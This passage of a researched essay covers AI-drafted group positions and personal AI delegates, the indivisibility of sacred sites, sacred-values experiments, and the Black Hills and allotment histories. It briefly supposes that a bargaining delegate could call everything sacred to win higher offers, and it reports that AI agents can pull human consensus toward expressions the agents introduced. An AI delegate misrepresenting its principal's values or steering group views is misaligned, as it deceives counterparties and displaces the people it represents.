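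These are strong reasons to distrust a spokesman who appears just when a company needs a signature, but weaker reasons to prefer individual delegates, because a system of delegates needs a membership list too. If the company's agent contacts only the 1,000 residents, someone has already decided, probably without any debate, that the 1,200 who moved away don't count. A group can also last without clear boundaries. People continued to think of the Poles as one nation through long periods when they had no state.

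### When AI drafts the group's position

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements (32, for example). A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule uses the predictions to pick a winner. In the trials, the members ranked the best few drafts themselves, criticised the winner, then chose among revised versions. A round took about 15 minutes.

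The study's 5,734 participants on the whole preferred these statements to ones that human mediators wrote, and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred them at just over 56%, so the preference was modest. Members' opinions also moved closer together.

The groups had at most five members. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay by a team that includes the machine's developers, suggests how 1,000 residents might use it. They would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Nobody has shown that this works, and the essay warns that larger groups might get short, bland statements.

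How minorities fared depends on what one measures. The same essay reports that the first drafts reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised drafts gave minorities more than their share. But *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review, points out that people's own opinions moved more towards the majority's. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) criticises the voting rule, the Schulze method, because it readily overrides a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. The 60 villagers who refused at any price might get a statement that describes their reasons well but still accepts the road.

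The machine has one advantage over counting answers question by question because members choose between whole statements. A competent draft will not include both the claim that the village must refuse a harmful road and the claim that a harmful road is acceptable. The machine should therefore avoid the three villagers' contradiction within any one statement, though the study was not designed to test this. But the procedure does not ensure that this month's statement is consistent with the one the group approved last month.

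*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human participants with delegates. On its public website, an AI agent interviews its user, remembers what it learns, and joins debates while the user is away. The agents write statements and rank them, and the Schulze method picks the winner. At the time of the paper, the site had 159 agents and 140 debates.

Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled one another more than those written after an interview on the topic. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.745 for opinions from memory alone and 0.649 for those from interviews, though only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Users rarely noticed or minded, and only eight of the 91 who submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents ever revised one.

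The winning statements were also vague. Two AI judges gave them average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both very specific and very representative, but their evidence is thin. It comes from ten debates, and the judges disagreed about how well the specific statements represented the agents. One judge preferred the specific version to a plain draft 26% of the time, and the other preferred it 87% of the time.

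The site also has no fixed moment of decision. Unless the person who started the debate closes it, the software recalculates the winner whenever someone edits an opinion or an agent adds a statement. This makes corrections easy but promises unreliable. The road company could sign a contract with the village on Monday and find on Thursday that the village's position had changed because a few agents had updated their rankings.

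Some evidence suggests that AI participants can change what a group agrees on. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports experiments in which people and AI agents played a game of describing things to one another and could settle on shared expressions. When there were few agents, they adapted to the humans. With a moderate number, agreement broke down. With many, agreement returned, but around expressions the agents had introduced. Choosing words in a game is much less serious than giving up a festival, so this is only a warning. If 1,000 delegates run on two or three models, their common position might come more from the models than from the village.

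AI can also help a group without writing its position. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 414 people in which a model assisted group discussions, but the members chose between the candidates themselves. Members held different pieces of information about the candidates. The model was best at bringing out the facts about the right candidate when it addressed the whole group, though the members' own messages did not differ clearly from those in groups where it helped people individually.

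### A decision, or a text that people approve of?

The Habermas Machine produces statements that its developers describe as intended for approval by the people involved. Approving a statement did not commit anyone to anything. Habermolt's statements have even less claim to be group decisions, since most users were absent when their agents ranked the statements.

Critics doubt that approval is enough even for a good debate. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* discusses several of these critics and finds a common theme, that people must also be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the Habermas Machine infers what participants want instead of asking them directly. This matters much more when delegates also do the voting than when participants vote on the drafts afterwards.

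*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project that tried to address this problem. Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used AI and human experts to draft joint statements. All the participants then voted on every statement without AI, and anyone could reproduce the count. The organisers added this vote because errors in the earlier steps could have undermined the claim that the statements were common ground. The result is good evidence of what the participants agreed on, but it doesn't bind them or the two peoples they come from.

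A vote can do more than measure agreement if a rule makes its result the group's decision. Waldron notes that saying a group decides by majority rule does not mean its decision is just the decisions of the members in the majority. The village could adopt such a rule for texts that AI drafts. For example, a statement might become the village's position when two thirds of the villagers approve it in person. The council would then have to act on it, and nobody could reopen it for five years without new facts. The villagers would make the decision, while the AI would draft the texts and could check each one against everything the village had already promised, which is dull work that councils often do badly.

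## Can a sacred place be divided or exchanged?

Whether the villagers answer through a council or 1,000 delegates, the road company can offer them two kinds of compromise. It can take only some of the shrine's land, which is a compromise only if part of a shrine is still worth having. Or it can take all of the land and give them something else in return, which is a compromise only if the villagers think something else could make up for the loss.

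Most of the evidence comes from conflicts between religious communities or nations, so applying it to AI delegates is an inference throughout.

### Why half a shrine may be worth less than half

Two sisters who inherit a wheat field can each take half and still grow wheat. Other things lose their value to the parties if they split or share them, like the baby that King Solomon offered to cut in two. Political scientists call a dispute over such a thing an indivisible issue. Ron Hassner argued in "To Halve and to Hold" (2003) that sacred places are often indivisible because of what worshippers believe about them. They regard the place as a single whole, so a wall through the middle would spoil both parts. They think its boundaries are fixed, so the parties can't make peace by agreeing to move them. They also think no other place can replace it.

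Any plot of land can be physically divided, so Hassner's claim that sacred places are indivisible is about beliefs. Some people have the authority to change what believers think their faith requires, and in *War on Sacred Grounds* (reissued by Cornell University Press, 2025), Hassner counts Jerusalem in 1967 and Mecca in 1979 as cases where they succeeded. After Israel captured Jerusalem's Old City, the country's chief rabbis told Jews not to enter the Temple Mount, where Muslims have their mosques. When militants seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca, Saudi religious scholars ruled that soldiers could use force inside it.

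A personal delegate can report that its villager would accept moving the altar fifty metres, but it has no authority to rule that the altar would still be holy there. If the villagers trust a priest to decide that, the company needs to talk to the priest before it talks to any delegate.

### Buying out one side, or drawing lots

Suppose two villages claim the same shrine. It is worth $10 million to either village if it stays whole, and nothing if they divide it. If they fight over it, each has an even chance of winning, but the fight would destroy a fifth of the shrine's value. Each village can expect half of $8 million, or $4 million, from fighting.

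*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) examines why states fight when some settlement would leave both better off. Fearon accepts that an indivisible issue could explain this in principle, but doubts that it often does, because states usually have other things to trade and can pay each other. One village could keep the shrine and pay the other $5 million, which leaves each with $5 million instead of $4 million. Fearon thinks the real puzzle is what prevents leaders from making such deals.

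Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the villages don't need to pay each other, because they could hold a lottery for the shrine. Let p be the chance that the first village wins a fight, and d the fraction of the shrine's value that fighting destroys. The first village expects p(1 − d) from a fight and p from a lottery with the same odds. The second expects (1 − p)(1 − d) from a fight and 1 − p from the lottery. If fighting destroys anything, both do better with the lottery. This is true even of people who enjoy risk, because the lottery is as risky as the fight.

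Powell concludes that indivisibility never explains a war by itself, since two sides could toss a coin for a shrine instead of fighting over it. They may still fight because the loser might refuse to hand it over. He compares the coin toss to binding arbitration, which saves two companies the cost of a lawsuit but is of little use if the loser can ignore the result and sue anyway.

The argument is valid if people care only about who gets the shrine and how much of it survives. But a believer may also care about how she loses it. If her village loses a coin toss, it has agreed to give the shrine up, whereas if it loses a fight, somebody has taken the shrine. Someone who believes she has a duty never to agree to give it up may prefer the fight, even if the odds are the same and the fighting damages the shrine. She would reject Fearon's payment for the same reason. Both solutions avoid dividing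 the shrine by having its holders exchange it, either for money or for a chance of winning.

### Settlements that change who is stronger

Delegates could run a fair lottery in seconds and hold money in escrow until the loser leaves, but they couldn't stop the loser from coming back. Powell shows that this lack of enforcement matters most when the balance of power is about to change, and his argument applies whether or not the land can be divided.

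Suppose the first village is growing quickly and will soon be more likely to win a fight. It could offer the second village a generous share now, but it can't credibly promise to keep the bargain once it is stronger. The second village may therefore fight now, even if neither village is mistaken about the other. In Powell's model, if the parties care enough about the future, it fights when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the first village's chance of winning and d is the share of the value that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a fifth of the value, Δ must be more than 25 percentage points. The second village would fight if it expected the first village's chance to rise from 50% to 80%, but not if it expected a rise to 70%.

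Sometimes a concession shifts the balance of power. Powell gives the example of the Golan Heights in the 1967 war, since whoever gains high ground is better placed to demand more. A promise to share a shrine might have a similar effect if worshipping there strengthens a community's later claim to own it. The dispute at Ayodhya, in northern India, suggests this fear is reasonable.

### The railing at Ayodhya

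The dispute was over 1,500 square yards of land. Many Hindus believe that the god Ram was born there. Muslims had a mosque on the land, the Babri Masjid, which they said the first Mughal emperor had built in 1528. The facts below come from *M Siddiq (D) Thr Lrs v. Mahant Suresh Das & Ors* (2019), the Supreme Court of India judgment that ended the main case.

The British colonial government made the first attempt to divide the site after riots in 1856–57, when it put up a wall of brick and iron bars six or seven feet high. Muslims were to use the inner part, which held the mosque, and Hindus the outer courtyard. The Court found that both groups had worshipped inside before then, sometimes peacefully and sometimes not.

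The wall didn't end the conflict. Hindus immediately built a 17-by-21-foot platform just outside it, and pilgrims stood at the railing and prayed towards the mosque's central dome, where they believed Ram was born. A complaint from 1860 describes people blowing conch shells during the Muslim call to prayer. In 1877, officials opened a second gate for the crowds of pilgrims, over Muslim objections. In 1885, a Hindu priest asked a court for permission to build a temple on the platform, and the judge refused because he feared riots. Rioters damaged the mosque's domes in 1934.

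In December 1949, fifty or sixty people broke into the mosque at night and placed idols of Ram under the central dome. A magistrate put the building under official control, let a few priests in to tend the idols, and kept the public behind the railing. Muslims never regained the mosque. A crowd destroyed it in December 1992, while the lawsuits over its ownership were still going on.

This history partly supports Hassner, because the worshippers who prayed through the railing clearly didn't think of their half as a complete holy place. But the two communities used the divided site for about ninety years, with a good deal of friction, and had shared it in some fashion before that. Partition failed if success means lasting peace, but it is less clear whether it was better than the alternatives people actually tried.

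The events of 1949 and 1992 fit Powell's account better. Officials and courts had set terms for using the site, and people who disliked those terms changed the situation there themselves. Faster bargaining would not have prevented that.

### From three shares to one owner

In 2010 the High Court at Allahabad divided the land again. It decided by two to one that the parties held the site jointly, and gave one third each to the Hindu side, the Muslim side and the Nirmohi Akhara, a Hindu religious order that claimed to have managed the temple. Each would have received about 500 square yards.

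The Supreme Court of India overturned this in 2019, and its official headnotes list several reasons. Nobody had asked the High Court to divide the land. The High Court had also given shares to the Muslim board and the Akhara after deciding that both had sued too late. The Akhara had asked only to manage the site, so its own claim did not entitle it to any of the land.

These reasons concern legal procedure and would apply equally to disputed land with no religious significance. But the judges added that division was not feasible even as a way to keep the peace, because the site was so small and splitting it would serve neither side's interests. They treated the two courtyards as one property and asked who had the better claim to the whole.

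No document settled who owned the site, so the Court looked at who had used it, how much and for how long. Hindus had used the outer courtyard without interruption since the railing went up, and there was evidence that they had worshipped inside before that. Muslims had prayed in the mosque until 1949, but could not show that they had had the inner courtyard to themselves before 1857. On the balance of the evidence, the Court ordered the government to hand the whole site to a trust, which could build a temple.

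Sharing a sacred place can weaken a group's later claim to it. The Muslims at Ayodhya had often complained about Hindu building and worship beside the mosque, but the authorities mostly let it continue. Over a century later, that use counted towards the Hindu claim to the whole site. A delegate could reduce this risk by insisting on a clause that shared use will never be evidence of ownership. The clause would protect its principal only if the dispute reached a court and the court respected it.

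### Five acres somewhere else

The Court also ordered the government to give five acres to the Sunni Central Waqf Board, which had sued for the mosque. The land could come from a larger area the government had acquired at Ayodhya or from a prominent place elsewhere in the town, and the board could build a mosque on it. Five acres is about sixteen times the area of the disputed site.

The judges held that unlawful acts in 1949 and 1992 had wrongly deprived Muslims of their mosque, and they presented the new land as a remedy that justice required, not as the price of the site. Judged only by size or market value, the swap would have been generous. But the judges didn't ask whether the board considered the new land as good as the old, and the board had no power to choose between them.

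Ayodhya therefore shows that a court can impose a substitute for a sacred place, but not that its holders would agree to one. The heirs of M. Siddiq, the first appellant, asked the judges to reconsider their decision in a *Review Petition* (2019).

### A god with a lawsuit

The god Ram was one of the winning parties in the Ayodhya case. Indian law treats a Hindu deity as a legal person that can own property and sue, much as a company can. Courts developed this rule because donors often gave land to a temple's idol. If the idol owned the land, the temple's managers couldn't treat it as their own. A manager, called a shebait, normally acts for the deity. If there is no lawful manager, or the manager acts against the deity's interests, a worshipper may sue as the deity's "next friend", as an adult can for a child.

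The deity's suit began in 1989, nearly forty years after the first of the other cases. Its supporters argued that the people already in court were pursuing their own interests and neglecting Ram's, and the Supreme Court of India agreed, based on the record. If somebody challenges a next friend's good faith, judges must check the next friend's intentions and ability to represent the deity, but they don't poll worshippers.

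The same suit named a second plaintiff, the birthplace itself. The Court refused to treat the land as a legal person. It asked how anyone would fix the land's limits, since devotees might disagree about them. A High Court judge had wondered whether the birthplace was a room, a house or a whole town, and whether a sacred river would count along its whole length. Lawyers for the deity answered that the path pilgrims walk around the site marks its edge, but the judges regarded the walk as an act of worship that did not set a boundary. This weakens one part of Hassner's account, because worshippers may be certain that a place is holy but unsure where it ends.

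The judges also objected that if the land were a person with rights of its own, every rival claim to it would disappear purely because one group of believers held it sacred. They were willing to let a deity claim the land, but the claim had to be decided under ordinary rules of evidence rather than settled in advance by faith.

In 1950, an individual worshipper had also sued for the right to pray near the idols. He died before the case ended, but his son could carry it on because the right belonged to the Hindu public and not just to his father. One person could therefore defend the shared right in court, but that doesn't mean he could have sold it.

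### Who makes a place indivisible?

Stacie Goddard, another political scientist, argued in 2006 that land becomes indivisible partly through the way people argue over it. Negotiators choose reasons that will win support at home. Some of these reasons leave no room for the other side to have a legitimate claim, and a leader who has publicly relied on them can't accept a compromise without contradicting himself. In a summary of her later book, included in *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009) on the politics blog Duck of Minerva, she denies that indivisibility is inevitable or built into territory. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* is also more hopeful than Hassner, based on research into how people come to regard land as sacred.

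The lawsuits at Ayodhya seem at first to support Goddard. In 1885, a priest asked to build a temple on a platform smaller than many living rooms. In 1950, a worshipper asked to pray beside the idols. In 1989, a suit in Ram's name demanded the entire site. At least before 1949, a court could have granted the earlier requests without excluding Muslims from the mosque altogether, but the 1989 suit left nothing to share.

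However, different people brought these suits, so no single person had increased their demands. The belief about the central dome was also much older than the demand for the whole site, since pilgrims were already praying towards the dome in the 1850s. The way people argued probably made an existing attachment harder to accommodate, but is unlikely to have created it.

If Goddard is right, delegates might help a little by exploring terms in private before anyone makes a public claim that rules out compromise. But they could also do harm, because a delegate that learns people offer more for what its principal calls sacred would have a reason to call everything sacred, and neighbours who hear that often enough may come to believe it.

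### Trades that people refuse to consider

A sacred value is one that its holders refuse to trade for money or other material goods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls an offer to make such a trade a taboo trade-off. A choice between two sacred values is a tragic trade-off, which people find painful but not shameful.

In an experiment that Philip Tetlock and his colleagues published in 2000, people judged a hospital administrator who could either pay for a boy's life-saving operation or save the hospital $1 million. They thought worse of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even if he chose to save the boy. When the choice was between two sick children, they thought better of him for taking his time. In the first case, they were offended partly because he had weighed a child's life against money at all.

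A villager might be upset to learn that her delegate had worked out what the shrine is worth to her, even if it then turned down every offer. This is awkward for any scheme of personalised prices, because the prices depend on such valuations.

Tetlock also found that people's commitments gave way rather easily in his experiments. This led to the suggestion that many sacred values are only "pseudosacred", meaning that people say they would never sell but find a way to compromise once refusing means giving up too much. If so, the 60 villagers who refused at any price may still accept a high enough offer.

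### Peace deals with money added

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, thought that this suggestion rested on weak evidence, because most earlier participants were North American students judging unrealistic stories. The team instead put realistic peace deals to people with much at stake in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, surveying 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

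Everyone in the experiments opposed the compromises on offer. The researchers distinguished strong opponents from moral absolutists, who would reject a compromise however much their people stood to gain. About 46% of the settlers were absolutists about giving up land, and 54% of the students were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return. Roughly four fifths of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

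In each experiment, a random third of participants heard a basic deal, another third heard the same deal with a material benefit added, and the rest heard it with a symbolic concession from the other side.

| Participants | Their side would | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises |
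| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Settlers | Give up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their right of return |
| Settlers | Recognise that the right of return is legitimate, but admit no refugees | Life free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish right to the land |
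| Refugees | Give up the right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Recognise the Jewish right to Israel and settle only in Palestine | Life free of Israeli violence | Israel recognises that the right of return is legitimate |

The researchers then measured participants' anger and disgust at the deal and their support for violently opposing it. They also asked refugees whether they would feel joy on hearing of a suicide attack.

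As an economist would expect, people who were not absolutists objected less when the deal came with money or peace. But the added benefit made absolutists angrier and increased their support for violence. The overall pattern was largely the same regardless of who paid or whether the benefit was money.

Symbolic concessions made absolutists less hostile. The odds that an absolutist student would be intensely angry or disgusted fell by about half. If 20 in 100 students would otherwise have reacted that way, the number would drop to about 11. The odds that a settler would intensely support violence fell by three quarters, although the effect on settlers' average level of that support was statistically much weaker.

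The concessions were designed to have no practical effect. The settlers' basic deal already kept refugees out of Israel, so the Palestinians' promise to give up the right of return would not change where anyone lived. Participants who heard about a concession did not seem any more confident that the deal would work. They seem to have cared that the other side was also giving up something sacred.

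### How far the results reach

The experiments are good evidence that an added payment can cause offence, because participants were randomly assigned to hear about one. They are weaker evidence about what people would do if the offer were real, since refusing $1 billion in a survey costs nothing. Someone hoping for better terms may also have reason to answer angrily. The study therefore challenges the idea that sacred values are only pseudosacred, without disproving it.

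The offers also differed from those a delegate would usually receive. In five of the six experiments, the benefit went to a whole people, and only the students' second deal paid families directly. A payment of $3,000 to one villager might offend her more, because it looks like a bribe, or less, because she needs it.

Scott Atran reports on the Library of Social Science website (2018) that he, Ginges and Douglas Medin also found that material offers could backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one conflict, but this is the team's own account of its work. *What Sustains Wars*, which draws on interviews by Atran, warns that attempts to buy off the most committed fighters could backfire.

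*Omission and Compromise* used a taboo trade-off framework to study political groups in Italy. It found that people on the left, centre and right could be equally unwilling to compromise on moral values that protect individuals, but differed more over values that bind groups together. So a value that concerns only individuals can be as hard to trade as one that concerns a community.

Other research on the same conflict is more hopeful. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* estimated how representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians valued 256 possible peace deals. Both groups preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular terms included freedom of movement and unrestricted access to holy sites for everyone, and deals with these terms generally did better than those offering a Palestinian state with more territory.

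This result doesn't contradict Ginges and colleagues, who chose groups with unusually strong views. A deal can appeal to a population as a whole while a minority finds it outrageous. The result suggests that people who would never divide a holy place, or give up their claim to it, may still agree about who can visit. According to the study, the result depends on the terms offered, and exposure to violence makes agreement harder.

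### What a delegate should do with a refusal

The usual way to find out someone's price is to keep raising the offer until she accepts. If the villagers resemble the absolutists in the survey, each higher offer will make them more hostile. The company would do better to first ask each delegate whether its villager wants to hear any offer of money. A delegate could also block such offers without troubling its villager.

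Some villagers will call the shrine sacred in the hope of getting more money. A company could perhaps distinguish them from sincere believers by offering something with no cash value, such as a public apology for surveying the land without permission. Such an offer might soften a believer's position but would give a bluffer no reason to change theirs.

None of this requires a group agent. The experiments recorded what individuals thought, one at a time, and a faithful delegate could convey the same refusal. People also refuse to sell private things, as when a widow may turn down any sum for her wedding ring, though nobody else has a share in it. A refusal alone therefore does not show that a good exists only for a group, whether the Sioux are refusing the money awarded to them for the Black Hills or 60 villagers are refusing $3,000 each.

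The concessions that reduced hostility, however, all came from a whole people or its state. In an interview that Ginges and colleagues quote, a Hamas spokesman said in 2006 that Israel should apologise for the events of 1948 before any talks about the right of return. A former Israeli general said that Israel could make a deal once it felt that Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. An individual Israeli could have apologised through her delegate, and an individual Palestinian could have offered recognition, but neither could have done so on behalf of their nation.

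The road company is a group agent and can apologise, though it probably has nothing sacred to give up in return. Two villages that claim the same shrine would have more to offer each other, because each could recognise that the place is also holy to the other. But if 900 people in one village sent that message separately and 100 refused, the other village would have good reason to ask whether it had been recognised at all.

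## What happened when common land was priced or split into individual shares

Unlike the people surveyed about Israel and Palestine, the Sioux, a group of related peoples on the northern Great Plains of the United States, have turned down real money. The government holds about $1 billion, perhaps $2 billion, to compensate them for the Black Hills, which they regard as sacred. Congress has also converted land that Native peoples held in common into individual holdings. From 1887 it divided many reservations into plots for individuals, and in 1971 it gave Alaska Natives shares in companies that own land. These events predate proposals for AI delegates, so any lesson for delegates is an inference.

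### The price of the Black Hills

In the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868, the United States set aside a large reservation for the Sioux, including the Black Hills. Giving up any part of it later required the signatures of three quarters of adult Sioux men. The treaty therefore specified who had to agree and how many of them, a rule the village with the shrine never had.

According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), prospectors then came looking for gold, and in 1875 President Grant secretly decided that the army should stop keeping them out. The same year, a government commission offered $6 million to buy the Black Hills or $400,000 a year to rent them. Sioux leaders knew about the gold and refused to sell for less than $70 million, so the talks failed.

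In 1876 Congress said it would stop feeding the Sioux unless they gave up the Black Hills. Many Sioux had no other food, because the army had taken the horses and weapons of those who surrendered. A second commission brought an agreement that was already written. Only 10% of adult Sioux men signed it, but Congress made it law in 1877.

The $70 million figure seems to count against the claim that the hills have always been beyond price, but the leaders may have named it as a way of refusing people who would not accept a plain no. Even if they meant it as a real price, miners were already moving in while they bargained, so it is poor evidence of what they would have wanted if they had been free to keep the land in peace.

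The Sioux could not sue until Congress allowed it in 1920, and they lost that case in 1942. They tried again before the Indian Claims Commission, a tribunal Congress created in 1946 that could award money but not land. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the market value of the hills in 1877, plus interest at 5% a year.

The total came to $105,994,430.52, according to *Different Horse v. Salazar* (2011), a later ruling about the same money by the U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota. The interest was simple, so each year added 5% of the original sum. Compound interest over the 103 years would have brought the total to about $2.6 billion, or 25 times as much. Although the judges had decades of evidence about market value, the total depended mostly on how they treated the delay.

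### Who refused the money?

All eight tribes in the case have passed resolutions against distributing the award. They believe that taking the money would end their claim to the land. Their refusal is therefore partly a legal strategy and does not show that they would reject money on any terms. In a 2011 report for the PBS NewsHour, Fritz and Sreenivasan describe a proposal that the tribes were preparing for Congress. The tribes hoped for financial compensation and shared ownership of more than a million acres of federal land in the hills. They were not asking for private property or Mount Rushmore. The government had set a precedent in 1970 by returning nearly 50,000 acres in New Mexico to the Taos Pueblo.

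CBS News' *9 tribes sue to stop exploratory drilling in Black Hills* reports that some Sioux tribes bought parts of Pe'Sla, a sacred meadow in the Black Hills where people hold ceremonies, in 2012, 2015 and 2018. The purchases did not give them control over the surrounding land. In 2026 nine tribes sued the federal government for letting a company drill for graphite nearby, allegedly without consulting them. A delegate that arranged the purchase of a shrine would face the same problem if the neighbours could still dig on their own land.

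In *There's more to the Black Hills Settlement than meets the eye*, James Giago Davies (2019), an Oglala Lakota columnist, disputes the usual account. He claims that every tribe wanted the money in 1980, and that many people who now call the land sacred were eager for a payment of about $500. He says the tribes had hired their lawyer to win money, and the lawyer did. Mario Gonzalez, a young attorney, then persuaded one tribe, the Oglala, to ask a court to stop the payment.

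Davies's opinion column looks back almost forty years, and the tribes had good reason to ask for money, because the tribunal could award nothing else. But Davies may be right that opposition grew after the award, though that would not make the present refusal insincere. Such growth would fit Goddard's argument that how people argue over land can make it harder to trade.

Davies also says the lawyers received $10 million as their share of the award. An agent who earns a percentage of the money has little reason to hold out for land. People who pay for an AI delegate should probably ask how its provider gets paid.

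Nobody outside the tribes and the government knows how much is in the fund today. Fritz and Sreenivasan put it at more than $1 billion in 2011, and South Dakota's public broadcaster, SDPB, put it at $2 billion in 2022. In 2025 the journalist Talli Nauman reported only speculation that the interest was worth over $1 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Management of Tribal Trust Funds* (2026) puts the total in all tribal trust accounts managed by the Interior Department's trust bureau at about $7.2 billion, so $2 billion would be more than a quarter of that.

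The secrecy is deliberate. Nauman reports that when a CNN journalist asked the Interior Department for the balance, the Oglala Sioux Tribe objected because businesses that knew the figure might bargain harder with the tribes, and because individual members might press for immediate payments. The first reason makes sense in a negotiation, but the second is more troubling because it means hiding the balance from members partly so that they will not ask for money that belongs to their own tribe.

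### Members who wanted their share

In 2009, however, 19 people from eight tribes sued to make the government distribute the money, as Red Lodge (2011) reports in *Lawsuit over Black Hills trust fund dismissed*. They wanted to represent a much larger class of members.

Their reason for suing is easy to understand. Fritz and Sreenivasan quote a former federal trustee who estimated that $1 billion divided among 100,000 Sioux would be $10,000 each. Federal law reserves at least 20% of such awards for tribal needs, which would leave each person at most $8,000, the average yearly income in the county that contains much of the Pine Ridge reservation. Gonzalez replied that people would spend individual payments in a year or two, and the tribes would have nothing to show for their ancestral lands.

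In August 2011, Judge Lawrence Piersol dismissed the case. He held that the plaintiffs had no individual legal interest in the award because it belonged to the tribes. He relied on an 1886 Supreme Court decision about land sold by the Cherokee nation. The nation had held the land for the common benefit of its members, but the Court decided that this did not entitle any member to a proportionate share of the proceeds.

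Piersol called the wish to receive a share before dying "understandable", but said it did not create a legal right. The tribes also had to be part of any case about their money, and nobody could make them join because they have sovereign immunity, a government's protection from being sued without its consent. He treated the disagreement as an internal tribal matter and left it to each tribe to decide whether to change its mind.

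The law treated this as what Peter Jones calls a corporate right, so 50,000 individual acceptances would have had no more legal effect than 19. One plaintiff's delegate could have told her tribal council that she wanted the money, or helped her campaign for a new council, but she had no individual share for it to release.

The ruling settled who could decide, but not whether most members agreed with the decision. Fritz and Sreenivasan mention polls in which younger Sioux were more willing to accept the money. Delegates could find out more reliably how many members would prefer payment, and on what terms. If members favored payment by a wide margin, the council would still have the legal power to refuse it, but would find it harder to say that the people had refused.

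The Sioux are not a single group agent either, since each tribe has its own government. Senator Bill Bradley introduced a bill in 1985 to return federal land in the Black Hills, but two of the eight tribes later withdrew their support, and he never learned why. President Obama asked the tribes to agree unanimously on a proposal before he would discuss one. *Tribes working to get Black Hills land returned* (Rooney, 2026) reports that all nine tribes now involved have approved resolutions supporting legislation to return the federal land. The initiative has moved slowly, having been in development since 2020, but the resolutions come from bodies that can bind their tribes.

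A group can also keep refusing money only as long as the government lets it. Western Shoshone tribes likewise declined an award for their land and asked for some of the land instead. According to *Timbisha v. Salazar*, the money remained untouched until Congress ordered its distribution in 2004. Congress could presumably do the same with the Black Hills money.

### From a nation's land to family plots

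The Black Hills award would have turned land into money all at once, while allotment did so more slowly, by first making the land individual property.

Many Native nations already had rules against individuals selling land to outsiders. According to the Native news outlet ICT, local groups could use land and trade the right to use it with other members, but the land belonged to the whole nation. In the 1830s, when the United States was pressing for land, the Creek and Cherokee passed laws forbidding village leaders to sell without permission from the national council. The laws were evidently meant to stop buyers who couldn't persuade the whole nation from finding one person willing to sign. Tribal authorities executed some prominent leaders for breaking this rule.

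The General Allotment Act of 1887, also called the Dawes Act, removed this protection on many reservations. In its original form, it gave 160 acres to the head of each family, 80 to a single adult and 40 to a child. The government would hold each plot in trust for 25 years, while the recipient could use it but not sell it. The recipient would then get full title (fee simple) and could sell to anyone. Officials could offer settlers the land left over after every member had a plot.

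A 1906 law let officials grant full title earlier to people they judged "competent". Dippel and Frye (2019), in *The Effect of Land Allotment on Native American Households*, compare this to programmes that pay people to change their behaviour. The policy rewarded families for living as the government thought they should, so it aimed to change how they lived as well as how they held land. But full title also made a family liable for property tax and let creditors take its land if the family fell into debt.

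Historians usually say that Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment. They attribute roughly 60 million acres of the loss to land that tribes ceded or the government sold as surplus, and about 27 million to sales by people who had received plots. No individual owner agreed to the first loss, so the second is more relevant to personal delegates, although many of those sales involved fraud or unpaid taxes.

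### One plot with 439 owners

Plots that stayed in trust caused a different problem. Many owners died without a will, and their heirs inherited shares in the whole plot instead of separate pieces of it. If each owner leaves three children, a plot that starts with one owner has 243 owners five generations later.

In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the Supreme Court described a 40-acre plot with 439 owners. It earned $1,080 a year in rent, and a third of the owners received less than five cents each. The government spent an estimated $17,560 a year administering it. The economists Jacob Russ and Thomas Stratmann blame the incomplete ownership rights that came with allotment for splitting reservation land into millions of such claims (Turtle Talk, *New Scholarship on Property Institutions and Income Dissipation in Indian Country*, 2014).

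Shared ownership makes land hard to use because so many people have to agree. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2019) write in *The Costs of 'Tenancy in Common'* that the heirs must agree almost unanimously to sell the land or change its use. If a lease needed all 439 owners to sign, and each had an independent 99% chance of saying yes, all of them would agree only about 1% of the time.

The case for AI delegates is strong here. Finding and writing to an owner who receives five cents a year is hardly worthwhile, but software could do both for almost nothing. Delegates could also arrange for relatives to swap tiny shares in many plots for a larger share in one. They could not make a stubborn owner agree, so the law might still need to let a large majority decide.

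Unlike the villagers with their festival, these 439 people own the plot together but share no activity. Many may never have met or visited the land, and they mostly need an easier way to make decisions. Allotment therefore created the difficulties of common ownership while removing much of what had made it worthwhile.

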